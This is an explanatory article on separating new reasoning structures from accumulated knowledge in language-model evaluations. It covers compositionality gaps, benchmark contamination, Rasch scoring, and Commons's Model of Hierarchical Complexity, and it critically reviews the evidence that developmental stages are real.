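# Telling new reasoning structures from accumulated knowledge in AI capability evaluations

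## What is the difference between knowing more and reasoning in a new way?

A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can improve its test scores in two different ways. Accumulation is improvement that comes from more stored facts, patterns or practised procedures, with no new way of combining them. Reorganization is improvement that comes from combining existing abilities in a new way, so that a whole class of tasks becomes solvable.

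Two children learning arithmetic show the difference. One memorizes sums. In the past month she has extended her times tables from 5 to 12, and each new entry lets her answer one more question. Given 3 × (4 + 1), she may well work from left to right and get 13. The other child has memorized fewer sums but understands that she must add inside the brackets before multiplying. She gets 15, and she can also solve 6 × (2 + 7) and any other problem of that form, even if she has never seen it before. The first child would still score higher on a test of mostly plain sums, because she has memorized more of them.

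Something similar happens in language models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten pairs of inputs and outputs that followed an unstated rule, such as "add 100, then double" (922 becomes 2044), and then a new input. Models that could add 100 and could double often failed to do both together. Researchers measure this failure with the compositionality gap, which is the share of combinations a model gets wrong among those where it gets every single step right. Over four kinds of task, the gap was 72% for the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family and 39% for the largest. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that OpenAI trained to reason in writing before it answers. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers are out of date, but the pattern is still easy to find in small models.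 *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test with 20 two-step chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Three models with between one and two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correctly answered 19 or 20 of the 20 single-step questions, but only 11 or 12 of the combined ones. A typical error was to stop after the first step and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

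If a model closed that gap without picking up a single new fact, that would be reorganization.

### Where the idea of stages comes from

The distinction is much older than language models. While working on intelligence tests in Paris, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) noticed that children of different ages make different kinds of mistakes. He concluded that their thinking differs in quality as well as in amount, and described four stages: sensorimotor (birth to about 2), preoperational (2 to 7), concrete operational (7 to 11) and formal operational (from about 11). His best-known tests involve two equal balls of clay. If someone rolls one into a sausage, a young child tends to think the amount of clay has changed. An older child can consider both length and width, and understands that the amount is the same.

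The evidence did not support the strict version of this theory. By the time Fischer and Bullock (1984) reviewed the research in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, studies had shown that children change gradually, at different speeds in different subjects, and along different paths. Fischer and Bullock kept two weaker claims. First, skills within one subject tend to develop in a fixed order. For example, children understand that the amount of clay stays the same before they understand this about its weight, and they understand it about weight before volume. Second, they argued that at some ages new types of ability appear quickly across many subjects, in addition to growth in existing abilities. They counted four such reorganizations between the ages of 4 and 18, but complained that most researchers had never specified how big a change must be to count. Learning to add, for instance,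 is a qualitative change but hardly a new level of thought. They proposed looking for a spurt on some continuous scale and a temporary drop in the stability of behaviour.

Rumelhart and Norman's *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring* (1976) drew a related distinction in memory research. It separated accumulating facts (accretion) from refining categories and routines that a learner already has (tuning, as when a typist speeds up) and from creating new structures for organizing knowledge (restructuring). Practice like the typist's counts as accumulation here because it adds no new combination. The paper was a sketch to guide later research and reported no experiment of its own, but two of its suggestions matter for testing. Rumelhart and Norman thought restructuring probably needs a critical mass of accumulated facts first, so a long stretch of accumulation is no evidence that a reorganization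 will never come. They also pointed out that a beginner and an expert can both perform a task with perfect accuracy and still do it differently.

Later psychologists tried to make the idea more rigorous by ranking tasks instead of minds. The most relevant scale here is Michael Commons's Model of Hierarchical Complexity (MHC), which ranks a task by how many times someone must coordinate lower actions into higher ones to complete it.

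### How developers train and test a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next word a little better. For example, Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models on one to two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the largest runs cost roughly $100,000 each.

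A pretrained or "base" model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers post-train it. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the kind that scored well more likely. Post-training accounts for a growing part of the gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's international scientific assessment of AI safety. This matters for telling new ways of reasoning from accumulated knowledge, because reinforcement learning could in principle reward a new combination of skills or just drill an old one.

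During training, developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at a given moment. Allen-Zhu's software, for instance, ran tests every few thousand training steps. Developers can also return to an old checkpoint and give it a newly invented test, which developmental psychologists can't do with a child's earlier state.

Checkpoints of small models have shown what looks like a reorganization in progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on made-up facts and some two-step combinations of them. The model first got the combinations in its training data right, which takes only memory. Long after that, with more training on the same data, it began to answer combinations it had never seen. It eventually got all of these right, provided the fact needed for the second step had appeared as the second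 half of some combination in training. If that fact had only appeared on its own, the model kept failing, even though it had stored the fact. The model could therefore combine some facts but not others, much as Piaget's stages turned out to hold in one subject and not in the next.

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed and mostly public set of questions with known answers. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers tend to report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, a model that does well on mathematics questions gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

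### Contamination

That inference fails most clearly when there is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. This can happen without cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: developers scrape the benchmark's files from the web, scrape blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the questions, or fine-tune on similar items. Some developers also add the test questions on purpose. Paraphrases and translations count as contamination too, and a search for exact copies misses them.

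Contamination is the purest form of accumulation, because the model has stored the test's answers. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* showed how much this can add to a score. Researchers gave four base models ordinary test questions and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions of the test, in order and with the correct solutions, and even repeated a typing error in the original. It reproduced 96% of one well-known programming test and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four, but fell to 68.55, the lowest, when the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong. This marking is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, so the true effect on the score is probably smaller than the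 full drop.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination raised most of their scores by similar amounts. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but a general rise would still give a false impression of progress when scores are compared with last year's.

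### Why an average score cannot tell the two apart

Even a perfectly clean test has a problem if it reports only one number. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, sixty require one fact each, and forty require combining facts that both models being compared already had at the start.

| | Fact questions (of 60) | Combination questions (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, before | 36 | 14 | 50% |
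| Model A, after | 56 | 14 | 70% |
| Model B, after | 36 | 34 | 70% |

Both models rise from 50% to 70%, so a league table would show a tie. Model A has learned twenty more facts but combines them no better than before. Model B now gets most of the combinations right without having learned any new facts.

Real averages hide differences of this kind. Allen-Zhu's models did respectably on a standard average of 13 benchmarks, with the larger Transformers (the usual design of language model) scoring about 67%. But the same models struggled with a very simple two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gets a third of these right, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached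 about 50% when the prompt held nothing else, but most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. These were base models with no post-training, so the result doesn't show what a finished commercial system can do.

Splitting the score helps, but Model B's row doesn't prove reorganization either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama model while it answered two-step questions correctly. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, they could see the antonym form partway through the computation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. A model might do that because it has stored the combined answer as one more fact, in which case a correct answer to a combination question reflects accumulated knowledge. A good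 test therefore needs combinations that are unlikely to have appeared in the training text.

### The Rasch model

Psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, have a standard tool for comparing test-takers and questions on one scale. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, is a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus item difficulty ("item" being the psychometrician's word for a question):

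P = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If ability is 1 unit above difficulty, P is 1/(1 + 0.37), about 73%. If ability is 2 units below, P is 1/(1 + 7.39), about 12%. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. In the 73% case, the odds are 73 to 27, and their logarithm is about 1, which matches the 1-unit gap between ability and difficulty.

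Under the Rasch model, when all test-takers answer the same questions, the estimate of ability depends only on the total score. Models A and B in the table both have 70 right answers, so they get the same estimate, which again hides the difference between them.

The difference reappears when the two kinds of question are scored separately. If, for simplicity, all questions of one kind are equally hard, then the success rates before the improvement, 60% on facts and 35% on combinations, make the combination questions about one logit harder than the fact questions. In the Rasch model that distance is the same for every test-taker. A plain gain in ability that raised the total to 70 would therefore add about 0.9 logits on both kinds of question, giving roughly 47 facts and 23 combinations. Model A has 56 and 14, and Model B has 36 and 34, so neither fits. For Model B the combination questions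 have become easier than the fact questions, which general improvement cannot cause under the Rasch model. A statistical search for reorganization can start from this kind of misfit. The saltus model extends the Rasch model to allow for it by letting whole groups of items become easier for test-takers who have reached a new stage.

### Does the test measure what its makers say it measures?

Psychologists call this construct validity. For AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as how strongly a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

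Reasoning is hard to measure separately from what a model already knows. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a model also has to read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three failed. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the score, much as the split table does. They also suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

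Statistical methods borrowed from psychology are not enough by themselves to separate knowledge from reasoning. Kearns shows that one common method, which infers a few underlying abilities from the pattern of many test scores, mostly picks up differences in the size of language models. Models differ in size in a way that human test-takers do not, and bigger models do better at nearly everything, so knowledge and reasoning rise together and are hard to separate statistically.

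The distinction has practical consequences for safety. If a model approaches a dangerous skill by learning one fact at a time, testers have a fair chance of noticing. If it already has all the parts and lacks only a way to combine them, it might make the same progress between two checkpoints, with little warning from its earlier average scores. Psychologists designed developmental scales to detect this kind of change in people, but psychometricians dispute how well the scales work even for people. Can researchers adapt them to language models, and what do their weaknesses mean for anyone hoping to catch a dangerous jump in capability in time?

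## How do scales of hierarchical complexity rank tasks?

Piaget usually gave a child a problem, asked for an explanation and inferred a stage from what the child said. The American psychologist Michael Commons, who developed the Model of Hierarchical Complexity with Francis Richards in the early 1980s, thought this mixed up the difficulty of the question with the quality of the answer. In *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, Commons separates the two by having an analyst first work out each task's order of complexity from the task alone, and only then look at which tasks a person can complete.

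Commons also distinguishes two kinds of task complexity. Horizontal complexity is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to complete a task, which information theorists count in bits. Reporting how one penny landed takes one bit, and reporting how a hundred landed takes a hundred. Vertical complexity is the number of times someone must organize lower actions into higher ones. Reporting on a hundred pennies only repeats the same simple action, so it is no more vertically complex than reporting on one. In theory, a learner can handle more horizontal complexity through accumulation alone, but more vertical complexity requires reorganization.

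### What moves a task up an order

Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, set three conditions for an action to rank one order above others. It must:

- have a definition in terms of actions at the next lower order;
- organize two or more of those actions;
- organize them in a way that is not arbitrary.

Their main example is a × (b + c). Simple addition and simple multiplication both belong to order 7 (primary). The combined expression belongs to order 8 (concrete) because it requires coordinating the two, either by adding b and c before multiplying or by multiplying each by a and then adding. The child who worked out 3 × (4 + 1) from left to right and got 13 could do both order 7 actions but could not coordinate them.

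Multiplication alone does not rank above addition, even though children learn it later. It can be defined in terms of addition, since 3 × 5 means 5 + 5 + 5. But those additions give 15 in any order, so multiplying does not require organizing them.

Commons and colleagues turn these conditions into axioms. Here h(a) is the order of an action a, and a ∘ b means doing a and b together. Two of the axioms only ensure that the orders form a ranking, so a more complex action gets a higher number, and if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. The next two axioms matter most to how the scale ranks tasks.

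Chain rule: h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)), if h(a ∘ b) = h(b ∘ a)

Coordination rule: h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)) + 1, if h(a) = h(b) and h(a ∘ b) ≠ h(b ∘ a)

When the sequence of the parts doesn't matter, the whole task has the same order as its hardest part. When the sequence matters and the parts are of equal order, the whole is one order higher than the parts. The conditions as written are hard to apply because they compare the orders of the two arrangements. The paper also gives a more practical test, which is to try the actions in every possible sequence. If all the sequences have the same outcome, the task is a chain, and if at least one has a different outcome, it is a coordination.

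The sum 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 contains three additions, and doing them in any of the 3! = 6 possible sequences gives 10. Its order of complexity is therefore max(7, 7, 7) = 7, and adding another fifty numbers wouldn't change that. The expression 3 × (4 + 1) contains two actions. Adding first gives 15 and multiplying first gives 13, so its order of complexity is max(7, 7) + 1 = 8.

The remaining axiom, which Commons and colleagues mark as optional, sets the distance between neighbouring orders at exactly 1. It would make every step up the scale equally hard, which only test results can confirm.

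The requirement that the parts be of equal order is easy to overlook. In 2 + 3 × (4 + 1), the sequence still matters, since the right answer is 17 and someone who begins with 2 + 3 gets 25. But adding the 2 only joins an order 7 action to an order 8 action, so the whole stays at order 8. By the same reasoning, a calculation could have twenty steps, each using the result of the one before, and still not exceed order 8. AI researchers often describe a problem's difficulty by the number of steps it takes, but that number is a weak indicator of the problem's order.

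*Organizing Components into Combinations* (Commons and Richards, 2002) lists several kinds of combination that do not raise a task's order. Repeating one action, as in the long sum above, is an iteration. A worksheet with some addition problems and some multiplication problems is a mixture. Washing the dishes and then taking out the trash is a chain, because either chore could come first. All of these are chaining in the broad sense, and a test made up of them can get longer without reaching a higher order.

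The axioms can be applied only after someone has decided what a task's actions are, which takes judgement. Commons and colleagues had four trained scorers rate an experiment in which a screen showed one of two letters for a few hundredths of a second and the participant had to identify it. The scorers rated the task order 3 for a pigeon, which sees arbitrary shapes, and order 6 for a human, who sees meaningful symbols. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a task's order doesn't depend on who attempts it. A language model, which receives letters as numbered tokens, would presumably need another rating.

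### From order to stage

With the tasks ranked, the definition of a stage is short. For a participant S and a set of tasks 𝒜:

stage(S, 𝒜) = max{h(A) : A ∈ 𝒜 and S completed A successfully}

Commons adds the words "at least once" to his version of the formula, so someone who solves every problem at orders 7 and 8, half of those at order 9 and one at order 10 is at stage 10. This is very generous, because a person who guesses on five questions with two possible answers each has a 97% chance of getting at least one right.

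In practice the pass mark is stricter. *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, a manual for scorers by Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), treats a person as settled at a stage when 95% of their performance is at that stage, and as in transition below that. The person must also use the right method. Someone can get 15 for 3 × (4 + 1) by adding 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1, but that is only a chain of additions, so the manual credits order 8 only to a person who coordinated the multiplication and the addition. A test that records only the final answer can't distinguish the two methods.

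The stage a person reaches also depends on which tasks are in the set. Nobody can score higher than the hardest task in it. The same person may also reach different stages in different subjects, and Commons regards this unevenness as normal. For a fair estimate, the manual recommends giving several tasks at different orders, including easy ones, in more than one subject.

Commons and Richards expect a particular sequence of behaviour between two stages. A child faced with 2 × (3 + 4) may first try addition, then multiplication, then switch between them, then "smash" them together without a proper arrangement, and finally coordinate them. The manual assigns decimals to these steps, so a person alternating between old methods on the way from order 11 to order 12 gets 11.6. The decimal describes a person's mixture of attempts over time, so it is consistent with the MHC's treatment of each task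 as either complete or not.

### The list of orders

The table follows the numbering of the 2014 paper. Later lists add an "automatic" order at 1, for single hard-wired reactions such as those of a one-celled organism, and number each order after it one higher. Primary is therefore 7 in some publications and 8 in others, and "order 10" can mean either formal or abstract.

| 2014 | Later lists | Name | Example of a task |
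|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Calculatory | Run a program on 0s and 1s |
| 1 | 2 | Sensory and motor | Move a limb, look at an object |
| 2 | 3 | Circular sensory-motor | Reach for something and grasp it |
| 3 | 4 | Sensory-motor | Respond correctly to a class of objects |
| 4 | 5 | Nominal | Use a single word, such as "cup" |
| 5 | 6 | Sentential | Say "cup of water" |
| 6 | 7 | Preoperational | Tell a story, follow a list of instructions |
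| 7 | 8 | Primary | Add, subtract, multiply or divide |
| 8 | 9 | Concrete | 3 × (4 + 1), long division, a fair trade |
| 9 | 10 | Abstract | Think in variables, or in "all", "some" and "none" |
| 10 | 11 | Formal | Solve an equation with one unknown |
| 11 | 12 | Systematic | Relate several variables to each other |
| 12 | 13 | Metasystematic | Compare whole systems, such as two legal systems |
| 13 | 14 | Paradigmatic | Build a new paradigm out of metasystems |
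| 14 | 15 | Cross-paradigmatic | Create a new field out of several paradigms |
| 15 | 16 | Meta-cross-paradigmatic | Reflect on cross-paradigmatic thinking itself |

Commons matches orders 0 to 3 with Piaget's sensorimotor stage, 4 and 5 with his preoperational stage, 6 to 8 with concrete operations and 9 to 11 with formal operations. (The order named "preoperational" therefore falls under Piaget's concrete operations.) Orders 12 and above go beyond Piaget's stages. According to the manual, very few people can solve cross-paradigmatic tasks, and for now researchers can only analyse historical examples. Nobody could build a test with dozens of questions from those examples.

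### The laundry problems

Commons and colleagues test the middle of the scale with questions about washing clothes. Each question gives the ingredients used in some past washes and whether the stain came out, then asks what will happen in a new wash. The format goes back to an experiment by Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, in which participants had to find out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. In such experiments, everyone got the same problem, and the researcher inferred each participant's stage from their explanation. The laundry test instead has a separate version for each of five orders, so the scorer only has to mark the prediction right or wrong.

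The primary version (order 7) shows two past washes with one ingredient each. One removed the stain and the other didn't. The new wash repeats one of them, so the participant only has to look up the result. The concrete version (order 8) shows four past washes and several ingredients. The participant can still look up the answer, but has to match a combination of ingredients rather than a single ingredient.

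At the abstract order (9), the participant has to isolate a variable for the first time. There are three past washes and two variables. An invented example in the same format:

| Bleach | Water | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Powder | Hot | Clean |
| Powder | Cold | Clean |
| Liquid | Hot | Dirty |

Hot water appears once with a clean result and once with a dirty one, so the type of bleach determines the result, not the temperature. A wash with liquid bleach and cold water should therefore come out dirty, although the table doesn't include that combination.

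The formal version (order 10) describes six past washes using four variables. The participant has to check the variables one at a time until one predicts every result. This method fails at the systematic order (11) because the result depends on two variables together, so the participant has to test rules about pairs. In one problem, the type of bleach and the water temperature jointly determine whether the clothes come out clean. If powder bleach works only in hot water, for example, someone who checks bleach and temperature separately will find dirty washes with powder bleach and dirty washes with hot water, and may conclude that neither matters. In another problem, either the right detergent or the right booster is enough to get the clothes clean.

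A higher-order task does not always contain more information. The abstract version ranks above the concrete one even though it has three past washes instead of four. The step from abstract to formal is less convincing, because the most visible change is from two variables to four, which could just be more of the same work. Commons and colleagues consider this step a coordination because the participant must organize many tests of single variables into a systematic search. Whether difficulty really jumps at that point for people is an empirical question.

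An earlier, related test had another weakness, which was that more than one rule could fit its observations. Participants had to work out what made plants healthy. The intended answer might be the plant food, but a particular combination of the other three variables (leaf lotion, pot size and amount of water) fitted the observations equally well. Commons and colleagues point out that any finite set of observations allows such alternatives. Almost no human participants noticed this one. A language model might, and a scorer who saw only its predictions could not tell which rule it had used.

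### Fischer's skill levels, with and without help

The laundry test presents problems from easy to hard, and Commons and colleagues acknowledge that solving the easy ones helps people with the harder ones. Kurt Fischer, the Harvard psychologist who reviewed the evidence on stages with Daniel Bullock, considered such help a central part of the theory.

Fischer introduced his skill theory in 1980. Lectica's *Skill theory* describes a skill as the capacity to act in a certain way in a certain context. During development, concepts change in kind from the actions of infancy to concrete representations, then to abstractions and, in a small percentage of adults, to general principles. Each of these broad periods is a tier, and within a tier people combine concepts in increasingly complex ways. Lancaster University's *Levels of development* gives the sequence within a tier as single sets, mappings,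 systems and systems of systems, and lists 13 levels in all. A system of systems becomes the single concept with which the next tier begins.

Fischer and Bullock illustrate the progression with social roles. At about 4, a child who has the single idea of a doctor can relate it to the idea of a patient, which is a mapping. From about 6 or 7, the child can understand that a man may be both doctor and father to a girl who is both his patient and his daughter. That is a system, because the child coordinates two roles for each of two people.

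This is very close to the MHC, in which higher actions also consist of lower ones in a definite arrangement. The main difference is what Fischer measured. He held that a person has no single level in a subject, but a range. The functional level is the highest that the person reaches alone, and the optimal level is the highest that the person reaches with good support. The gap is large, as Fischer's estimates in EduTech Wiki's *Cognitive development* show:

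| Level | Age with support | Age without support |
|---|---|---|
| Representational systems | 6 | 7–12 |
| Single abstractions | 10 | 12–20 |
| Abstract mappings | 15 | 17–30 |
| Abstract systems | 20 | 23–40, or never in many domains |
| Single principles | 25 | 30–45, or never in many domains |

Support can be modest. Fischer and Bullock describe a father who helps his daughter with a jigsaw puzzle by stating the goal, giving hints and lining up a piece so she can see where it goes. A more familiar problem or an example to imitate can have the same effect. According to *Growth Cycles of Brain and Mind*, an account of this research from the education association ASCD, people usually reach their optimal level only with strong support of this kind and do most of their thinking at lower levels.

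The MHC manual estimates that examples and prompts probably lower the demands of a task by one order. If so, someone who solves a formal-order problem after seeing a worked example has shown only the ability needed to solve an abstract-order problem without one. Every kind of help probably doesn't lower the demands by exactly one order, but a stage still means little unless the tester also reports the support given. This also applies to language models, which often get worked examples in the prompt.

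### Scoring an answer instead of a task

Unlike laundry problems, many of the questions that interest developmental psychologists have no right answer. If an interviewer asks whether people should keep their promises, a person can reply at almost any level of complexity. The question has no fixed order of complexity, so the scorer has to determine the order from the reply.

In the manual by Commons and colleagues, the scorer transcribes the interview word for word, divides it into numbered statements and looks for statements that coordinate others. Two abstract statements may combine into a formal one, two or more formal statements into a system, and two or more systems into a metasystem. The score is based on the statement that coordinates the most. An average would be misleading because every complex argument also contains simple statements. A reply that takes a position without justifying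 it gets no score.

In one of the manual's examples, a speaker reasons that relationships depend on trust, that making promises is one way to build trust, and that it is generally better to make promises even though people cannot always keep them. This reasoning counts as systematic (order 11) because it weighs several abstract relationships against each other. A speaker who treats promises and contracts as two expressions of a single principle, mutual trust, reaches the metasystematic order (12).

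The manual also lists words typical of each order, such as "if ... then" and "therefore" for formal and "bureaucratic" or "capitalist" for systematic. It suggests using them only for a first impression, before analyzing how the statements fit together.

Theo Dawson, a developmental psychologist who worked with both Commons and Fischer, developed this kind of scoring further with her own rules for scoring texts. These were at first also called the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System, and later became the Lectical Assessment System. Lectica, the organisation she founded, derived the rules from Fischer's levels and uses them to score tests in different subjects on the same scale. The system's levels 10, 11 and 12 correspond to Fischer's abstract mappings, abstract systems and single principles, and so to formal, systematic and metasystematic in the 2014 numbering of the MHC.

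Lectica illustrates the scale with the report card of a student called Marilyn, whose scores rose more slowly and less evenly in social studies than in physical science. Her social studies score dropped in grade 8, when she disliked the teacher, and again in grade 10, when she was ill on the day of the test. A single low score on such a scale can have ordinary causes like these, and Marilyn is unlikely to have lost a way of reasoning and then regained it.

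Scoring by hand is slow, so Dawson and the psychometrician Mark Wilson also built a computer program, the Lexical Abstraction Assessment System, which estimates the level of a text from its vocabulary. This works to the extent that certain words appear mainly in texts that human scorers place at high levels. The program bases its score on the word lists in Commons's manual, where they were only a starting point.

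Ranking a task in advance and scoring the wording of an answer can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same person. A participant who correctly answers a systematic laundry problem with only the word "clean" has completed an order 11 task, but an interview scorer would have nothing to score. The same scorer would credit someone who repeats a sophisticated argument from a book for its structure, whether or not that person could have constructed it. Language models are trained on many such arguments, so for them a high score on wording is much weaker evidence of reorganization than success on new problems of known order.

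### Where machines fit

Commons and colleagues use a computer running a written program as their example of order 0, the lowest on the MHC scale, because it does exactly what the programmer wrote and has no flexibility. A simple reflex ranks higher, at order 1, because the organism responds to something in its surroundings.

A pocket calculator with bracket keys gives 15 for 3 × (4 + 1), which is an order 8 task, so the formula oddly puts the calculator at stage 8. We can keep it at order 0 only if we credit the coordination to the programmer, who decided in advance that brackets come first.

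Commons expected machines to move beyond order 0 and proposed building the higher orders out of "stacked" neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting its parameters, as a language model does. In a stack, each network learns to recognize patterns, and each new layer of networks corresponds to one more order. Commons obtained a United States patent on such a design, *Intelligent control with hierarchical stacked neural networks* (2015). In *Hyper Smart Developmentally Based Stacked Neural Networks*, Leite and Commons apply the MHC to an AI architecture and to the balance beam, a physics problem that Piaget also used. They predict that androids built on these principles will be at least as smart as humans and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human.

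That is a proposal for how to build AI, but today's language models were built differently. Their developers did not assign one layer to each order. The models do not fit the description of order 0 either, because no programmer wrote a rule about brackets for them to follow. The axioms describe only the task, so we cannot use them to tell whether a model coordinated the actions itself or reproduced a stored combination.

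## How good is the evidence that the stages are real?

The MHC's most modest claim about test results is that tasks of a higher order are harder, and the evidence for it is good. A stronger claim is that difficulty jumps from one order to the next instead of rising smoothly, and a stronger one still is that every jump is the same size. The claim that matters most here is that people move up the scale by reorganizing what they can already do. The evidence for these last three claims is weaker than the published statistics suggest.

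### The laundry study

Commons and colleagues gave the laundry problems to 113 unpaid adults recruited through online mailing lists. All had finished high school, and 78 had a university degree. The test had about a hundred questions, from the primary order (7) to the systematic order (11). The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, which uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers, not the questions' orders.

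The difficulties ranged from -4.56 logits for the easiest primary question to 3.94 for the hardest systematic one. Someone with an ability of 0 would get the first right 99% of the time and the second 2% of the time. The easiest question of each order was harder than the hardest question of the order below. The correlation between order and difficulty was 0.983, so order accounted for about 97% of the variation in difficulty.

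The researchers then measured the item gaps, the empty stretches between the hardest item of one order and the easiest of the next. They compared the average gap with the average distance between neighbouring questions inside each order:

| Where | Average distance in logits |
|---|---|
| Between primary questions | 0.081 |
| Between concrete questions | 0.066 |
| Between abstract questions | 0.049 |
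| Between formal questions | 0.033 |
| Between systematic questions | 0.071 |
| Across the four gaps | 0.655 |

In all five comparisons the gaps were larger by far more than chance would explain.

This is an impressive result for a theory that ranked the questions in advance. It also agrees with two earlier studies that Commons co-authored, one of balance-beam problems and one of scientific competence, in which order explained over 90% of the variation in difficulty.

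### What else could produce the gaps?

One weakness of the gap test is that the distance between neighbouring questions depends on how many questions there are. Twenty questions spread evenly over one logit are 0.05 logits apart, and forty are 0.03 apart. Adding near-copies of existing questions therefore makes any gap look bigger by comparison, even though the tasks and the people haven't changed.

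It seems fairer to compare the gaps with the width of the orders. The systematic questions alone span about two logits, three times the average gap. The study's map sorts questions into rows a quarter of a logit high. Two of the four gaps (primary to concrete and formal to systematic) are only one empty row wide, and the primary and systematic orders also have single empty rows inside them. The other two gaps are three rows wide and look more convincing. One of them is the step from abstract to formal, where difficulty did jump, but the table of past washes also got much bigger at that step.

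Questions of the same order were also likely to cluster because they followed one template. The map labels ten of the formal questions "f1" and the other ten "f2", so there were probably two tables of past washes with ten predictions each. Someone who finds the rule in a table will get nearly all ten predictions right, while someone who misses it will get many wrong. The twenty questions may therefore provide little more information than two questions would. The Rasch model assumes that, for a given ability, success on one question doesn't affect the chance of success on another, and questions that share a table probably violate this assumption.

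Suppose an arithmetic test has twenty sums of two numbers, twenty of ten and twenty of thirty. All of these belong to order 7, because adding more numbers is only chaining. People make more slips in longer sums, so the questions would still form three clusters, and the same statistical test would very likely find significant gaps between them. To show that coordination causes the gaps, researchers would need several unrelated formats at each order. The two formal sets did fall in the same narrow band, which slightly supports the theory, but both used the same format.

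Commons and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Commons in which participants solved balance-beam, algebra, infinity and laundry problems. A problem's order predicted performance very closely, with coefficients between 0.92 and 0.98. Adding the number of calculations to the prediction raised the explained variation by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that higher-order problems are harder just because they take more calculations. The evidence is weaker if the higher-order problems in the test also mostly took more calculations, because a regression would then have trouble separating the two effects.

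More worryingly, the questions ran from easy to hard, and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. Imagine a group in which everyone can answer every question correctly, but a fifth of those still taking part give up at the end of each block. The success rates for the five blocks would be 100%, 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%. The questions would fall into five tight clusters in the predicted order, even though nobody found any of them difficult.

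The paper gives no count of blank answers, but some participants seem to have quit. The map also shows the participants' abilities, and the tallest bar is in the gap between the primary and concrete problems. The people in that bar apparently solved most of the primary problems and few of the concrete ones. A concrete problem only requires finding a matching wash in a list of four, and everyone in the study had finished high school, so it seems more likely that many of them lost interest than that they couldn't solve the problems.

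The fixed sequence also has an opposite effect, because practice on the easy problems should narrow the gaps. Shuffling the questions and scoring only attempted ones would show how much each effect matters.

### Is the ranking true by definition?

An older objection applies even to a perfectly run test. In *The Stage Question in Cognitive-Developmental Theory* (1978), the psychologist Charles Brainerd argued that some developmental sequences could not have come out in any other order. If a later task consists of an earlier task plus something extra, nobody can master the later one first. The order then follows from how the tasks are defined, so finding it in people is not evidence about the mind.

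The MHC builds its higher tasks this way. Suppose someone gets each part of a problem right 90% of the time, and the slips are independent. They will get a four-part problem right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. That makes it about 1.55 logits harder than one part alone, which is close to the average distance between neighbouring orders in the laundry study. Slips alone can explain a difference of this size, without any new way of combining the parts.

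Brainerd's second complaint was that Piaget's stages described children's behaviour without explaining it, because psychologists had no way to measure the supposed cause separately from the behaviour. The MHC does better here. An analyst can determine a task's order before anyone attempts it, so it isn't circular to say that a problem is hard because of its order. But this doesn't explain what changes in a person who becomes able to solve it.

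### Are the orders equally far apart?

If the orders were equally spaced, researchers could treat them as units of measurement, and moving from order 7 to 8 would be as big a step as moving from 10 to 11. Commons and colleagues ran several tests and could not reject equal spacing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the spacing is equal, but they still write in their abstract that the orders "were equally spaced".

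They also tested how uneven the spacing between orders could be before their analysis would detect it. They shifted each order up or down at random and checked whether the shifted orders predicted difficulty significantly worse. Shifts of 0.25 of an order did so only at the lenient 10% threshold, while shifts of 0.35 did so at the usual 5%. The data are therefore compatible with orders that are a quarter of a step out of place.

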